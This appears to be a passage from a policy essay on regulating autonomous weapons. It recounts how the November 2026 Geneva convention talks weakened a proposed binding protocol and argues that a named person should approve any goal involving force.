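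| British definition, 2017 | Not counted as autonomous | Not counted as autonomous | Counted as autonomous; Britain said it did not want such weapons | Counted as autonomous |

The table leaves out agents that only advise, which these texts hardly restrict. This gap in the rules is serious because the American military is buying such agents for battle management. Existing law partly fills it. A commander can't fulfil the duty to take precautions without knowing what the attack is meant to achieve, because that helps determine how much civilian harm would be excessive. An officer who approves a target without asking which goal it serves may already be failing in that duty.

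### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

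*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Its supporters then made one concession after another. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

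The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view is defensible because the group must at least produce a text, but the United States and Russia can each still veto that text or its legal force.

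The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, it had said that the weapons could make war less harmful and that each state should choose its own forms of human control (United Nations). China had asked at the same meeting for a mandate that everyone could accept, without calling for a binding treaty.

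Russia's argument is partly right. Proportionality applies to an attack whether a person or a machine sets its goal, and a new treaty would not change that. But existing law has no explicit rule about whether a person must set or approve the goal, and states already disagree about what the law implies for autonomous weapons. That disagreement would remain if each state chose its own forms of control.

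The American and Chinese leaders also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Both governments could keep to it and still let a machine set the goal, because an officer who picks one of three options from a machine is involved in the decision even if the machine chose the goal behind all three.

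Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as most states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after the convention's rules on mines proved too weak. Such a treaty could require human approval before a weapon adopts a goal that involves force. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but it might make their weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

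Within the convention, the experts could close much of the gap by defining "mission parameters" to include the mission's goal and any sub-goal that involves force. They could also require a named person to approve each such goal and the civilian harm it may justify. The Pentagon is already rewriting its directive, so it could extend the rule on commander and operator intentions from single engagements to whole missions without waiting for agreement in Geneva.
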